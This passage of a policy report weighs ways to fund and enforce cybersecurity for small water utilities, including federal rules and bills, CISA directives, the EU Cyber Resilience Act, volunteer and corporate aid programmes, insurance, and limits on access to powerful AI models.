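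Iowa's main public objection was that the rule would raise water prices. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule* (2023) predicted significantly higher prices in small and rural systems. The increase would depend on what the inspectors demanded. If 1,200 households shared the $5,000 in the example, each would pay about $4 more a year, but new controllers could cost them far more. A rule without funding makes a town's customers pay for protection that partly benefits other people.

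A 2018 law requires drinking water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computers, but the assessment is still voluntary for smaller systems. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) puts the number of these smaller US systems at about 45,000, compared with roughly 5,000 larger ones. Hinchman's total of 153,000 also includes places with their own supply, such as schools and campsites. The EPA can order repairs in an emergency, but it told the GAO that its authority to fill the gaps in the assessment rules was significantly limited.

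One of the two proposals to replace the failed rule comes from the industry, which wants a new organisation, run with its own experts, to write and oversee the standards. According to *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute, the organisation's minimum standards would mainly cover utilities that serve 3,300 people or more. That would spare small towns the expense but leave out about 90% of water systems.

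The other proposal, the Water Cyber Shield Act, would have the EPA set the standards and require utilities to correct serious weaknesses. It would also provide $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. *Summary Water Cyber Shield Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, argues for combining federal oversight with more resources because the costs are already reaching people's water bills. The industry's main objection is that the EPA would apply one set of rules to very different utilities. But the bill would answer the complaint about unfunded rules if Congress provides the money.

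### Orders that bind only federal agencies

In February 2026, CISA issued a binding directive, BOD 26-02, ordering civilian federal agencies to remove unsupported edge devices, such as old routers and firewalls. Agencies have three months to list the devices, a year to remove a first group, and 18 months to remove the rest, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security* quotes CISA's acting director as saying that such devices "should never remain on enterprise networks". But the directive does not bind towns, and CISA, FBI and NCSC's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) only encourages other organisations to follow it.

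The June directive on patching, BOD 26-04, gives agencies three days, its shortest deadline, to fix flaws that meet all four of its criteria for urgency. Agencies must also check whether an attacker has already got in. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that only 1% of the flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. CISA hopes that postponing the less urgent fixes will free staff for the urgent ones.

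Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The deadlines apply from 7 December 2026, so there is no record of compliance yet. Government auditors say that federal agencies haven't taken steps to secure operational technology that were already mandatory. Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, describes calls for a separate directive on operational technology.

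Government purchasing can spread these requirements further. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has made its new rules on finding and handling vulnerabilities mandatory from the same date. A town that uses one of those services would benefit from faster repairs without paying separately. But the town's pump controller isn't a cloud service, and federal agencies may never have bought one like it.

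### Requiring makers to supply patches

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, gives makers most of the duties. From 11 December 2027, companies that sell products containing software in the EU must design them securely and supply free security updates. The support period must reflect how long customers are likely to use the product, and is normally at least five years. Since September 2026, makers have also had to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. Serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

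This approach makes good economic sense because a maker can write one patch for all its customers. If a patch costs $100,000 and 10,000 customers share the cost through the purchase price, each pays $10. But if a rare controller has only forty owners, each would pay $2,500 for the same patch. Makers of such equipment may therefore raise prices a lot or stop selling it in Europe, which is probably the main objection to using this approach for neglected infrastructure.

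The Act will also be slow to help. Makers must report attacks on older products too, but they don't have to supply updates for equipment sold before December 2027 unless they substantially change it. Industrial hardware lasts so long that some controllers that makers have no duty to update could still be running in the 2050s.

### Public money and shared staff

National funding suits infrastructure defence because the benefits cross town boundaries, but in the US it has become less dependable. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA is conducting a year-long review of its services as it rebuilds after staffing cuts. In Sabin's *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, Mayuresh Dani of Qualys says that federal cuts and uncertainty about grants to state and local governments leave communities more vulnerable.

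Existing programmes may not suit small utilities. *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale* (2026) discusses the main federal cybersecurity grants for states and localities under the heading "How Federal Programs Are Failing Rural Water". The EPA has offered $9 million for drinking water, but that has to cover natural hazards as well as cyberattacks. FDD reports that only 1% of community drinking water systems belong to WaterISAC, which shares security information, because small operators can't afford its fees. A bill to subsidise membership has stalled in a congressional subcommittee.

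The $600 million a year in the Water Cyber Shield Act would be a large increase. Divided equally among the roughly 50,000 systems that Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky count, it would come to $12,000 each, more than twice the cost of the gateway and monitoring in the example. Wastewater plants would also need some of the money, and large cities would probably take more than an equal share.

In an October 2026 proposal, Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky support more federal money, with stronger defences for large utilities and hands-on help for small ones. They describe the small systems as below the "cyber poverty line", meaning that they lack the money, staff and expertise to protect themselves whatever the law requires. Requiring each of these utilities to hire a specialist would achieve little, but several dozen could share one.

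The US Department of Agriculture's circuit riders travel between rural water systems to help with operations and regulations. In a year-long pilot that ended in 2025, they also helped with cybersecurity. FDD reports that they completed 24 full assessments and made nearly 300 direct contacts with utilities. Operators were most willing to take part when somebody came in person and used plain language. The House and Senate versions of the Farm Bill would create permanent teams for this work.

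The pilot was tiny, but a national version might not be very expensive. Assuming one person could assess 50 utilities a year and would cost $100,000, 180 people could visit all 45,000 small systems in five years for $18 million a year, or $2,000 per assessment. Carrying out the recommendations would cost more, and the utilities would have to do that themselves. If an installer adds a modem a month after a visit, it may also go unnoticed until the next visit five years later.

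Sharing employees could also ease a staff shortage that money alone can't solve quickly. The Aspen Institute cites a survey in which 52% of full-time water operators planned to retire within ten years. Many of them must be the people who know how the undocumented wiring works. Aspen Digital recommends centralised technical support for many utilities, and notes that volunteer programmes have begun to combine their services.

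### Free help from companies and volunteers

Several aid programmes started in 2026, most of them after the summer attacks on water systems.

| Programme | Start in 2026 | What it offers | Planned or reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water Watch Center | August | free monitoring and advice | rural utilities in 26 states by November |
| White House's Project Watershed 250 | 31 August | free government and company services for six months | water utilities in Texas |
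| Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | 8 October | AI models, on-site engineers and research on threats | customers of 11 founding partners |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | 20 October | $10 million in equipment, software, installation and training | up to 500 utilities |

The National Rural Water Association and the hacker group DEF CON Franklin jointly run the Water Watch Center, which pays security firms to serve rural utilities (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). The center grew out of a two-year trial that recruited nearly 450 volunteers to work with utilities in seven states. In Wilder, Idaho, one volunteer set out what the city should do in only a handful of meetings, and a city employee then did the work (Cybersecurity Dive). This is encouraging because Wilder had no security staff, though it did have an employee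 willing and able to follow the advice.

The Community Cyber Resilience Foundation has the clearest budget. Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, reports that Accenture, a consulting firm, will install tools from the security firm Dragos, and that the SANS Institute will train staff. If the foundation reaches its maximum of 500 utilities, it can spend an average of $20,000 on each. That could help a small plant considerably, but even 500 small water systems would be only about 1% of the total. Any US water, electricity or gas utility with annual revenue below $100 million can apply, which by the founders' estimate includes 97% of utilities, so the best-organised applicants may take the places before the most neglected utilities hear of the scheme.

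Anthropic's programme works through firms that already protect infrastructure. Anthropic (2026) concedes that Project Glasswing uncovered many vulnerabilities but hasn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. Sabin (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't said who will pay for the computing, and that it is unclear how the partners will test and install repairs without disrupting a plant. The second gap matters more for old equipment. Constantin (2026) quotes a description of such infrastructure as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

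These programmes also depend on some of the same companies. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) lists 13 firms providing services in Texas, including Dragos and Palo Alto Networks, which are also partners in Anthropic's programme. Dragos is also a founder of the $10 million foundation. The programmes' combined advertised reach could therefore overstate how many utilities these firms have the staff to help.

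The main objection to voluntary aid is that it can end when the donors lose interest, or turn into a subscription that the town can't afford. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky say the Texas pilot is well intentioned but doesn't address the underlying causes. The pilot's six months might be enough to disconnect exposed controllers, but hardly enough to replace them.

Even free help takes staff time. A course that takes 20 hours, for example, uses half of an operator's working week. Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a pilot of free training in which many utilities showed interest but far fewer finished the course. Its first recommendation is to recognise that free "is not enough", and its second is to include hands-on assistance.

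### Insurance and liability

Insurers can encourage defence by charging careless customers more or refusing to cover them. They commonly ask whether staff use two-factor authentication, whether backups would survive an attack, and whether any software is past its end of support. A utility with an old controller and a factory password may struggle to give good answers. Hulme writes in *Navigating Cyber Insurance in a Recession* that risks that could hit many policyholders at once can lead insurers to raise premiums or consider an organisation uninsurable. A refusal may persuade a utility to make repairs if it can afford them, but a utility that can't will be left uninsured with the same old controller.

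Insurance doesn't remove the externality, because a policy mainly covers the owner's own losses. In the example, insuring the utility's $20,000 loss at a 10% risk would cost about $2,000 a year before the insurer's expenses. The gateway would reduce that premium by $1,600, which is less than its $3,000 cost. The insurer has no reason to consider the other $180,000 in losses unless the utility would have to pay for them.

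Attacks by states are especially difficult to insure. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for a cyberattack, and its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers, as Hulme reports in *Merck Ransomware Insurance Ruling Helps Clear Fog of Cyberwar*. But since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. An attack that stops one town's pumps may not be damaging enough to be excluded, but with the United States and Iran at war in 2026, the town could face a long dispute with its insurer over whether it is covered.

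Legal liability could make the utility count the whole $200,000. But a town-owned utility would have to raise the compensation from the same customers who suffered the loss, and many public bodies have some legal immunity from such claims. Makers are a more promising target because they can spread the cost over all their sales. A revised EU directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation from the maker of defective software without proving negligence. It covers only harm to individuals, such as injury or damage to their homes, so a utility couldn't use it to recover the cost of ruined pumps.

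### Buying time by restricting AI models

Governments and AI companies can also try to keep the strongest models away from attackers while owners improve their defences. Much of the burden then falls on AI companies, which lose sales, and on legitimate users, who have to prove that they are trustworthy. A small utility probably wouldn't apply for special access, so it would have to rely on a security firm that had it.

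The National Academies experts think that controls on access to leading models, on exports of critical hardware and on the distribution of models could slow the spread of the most powerful attack abilities. But they doubt that these controls would be comprehensive or last long, because capable models, including open-weight ones, come from many countries. They conclude that long-term security will depend more on resilience than on restricting access.

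The delay may be too short for the owners who need it most. AISI's most recent estimate put open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading ones. An organisation that takes the median 43 days to repair a flaw could use that time well. But even federal agencies, which have budgets and specialists, have up to 18 months to remove their unsupported edge devices. John Gallagher of the security firm Viakoo told Sabin that attackers will always be faster while defence depends on "bureaucratic budget cycles and multiyear legislative processes". A town that sets its budget once a year could spend the whole delay waiting for the next vote.
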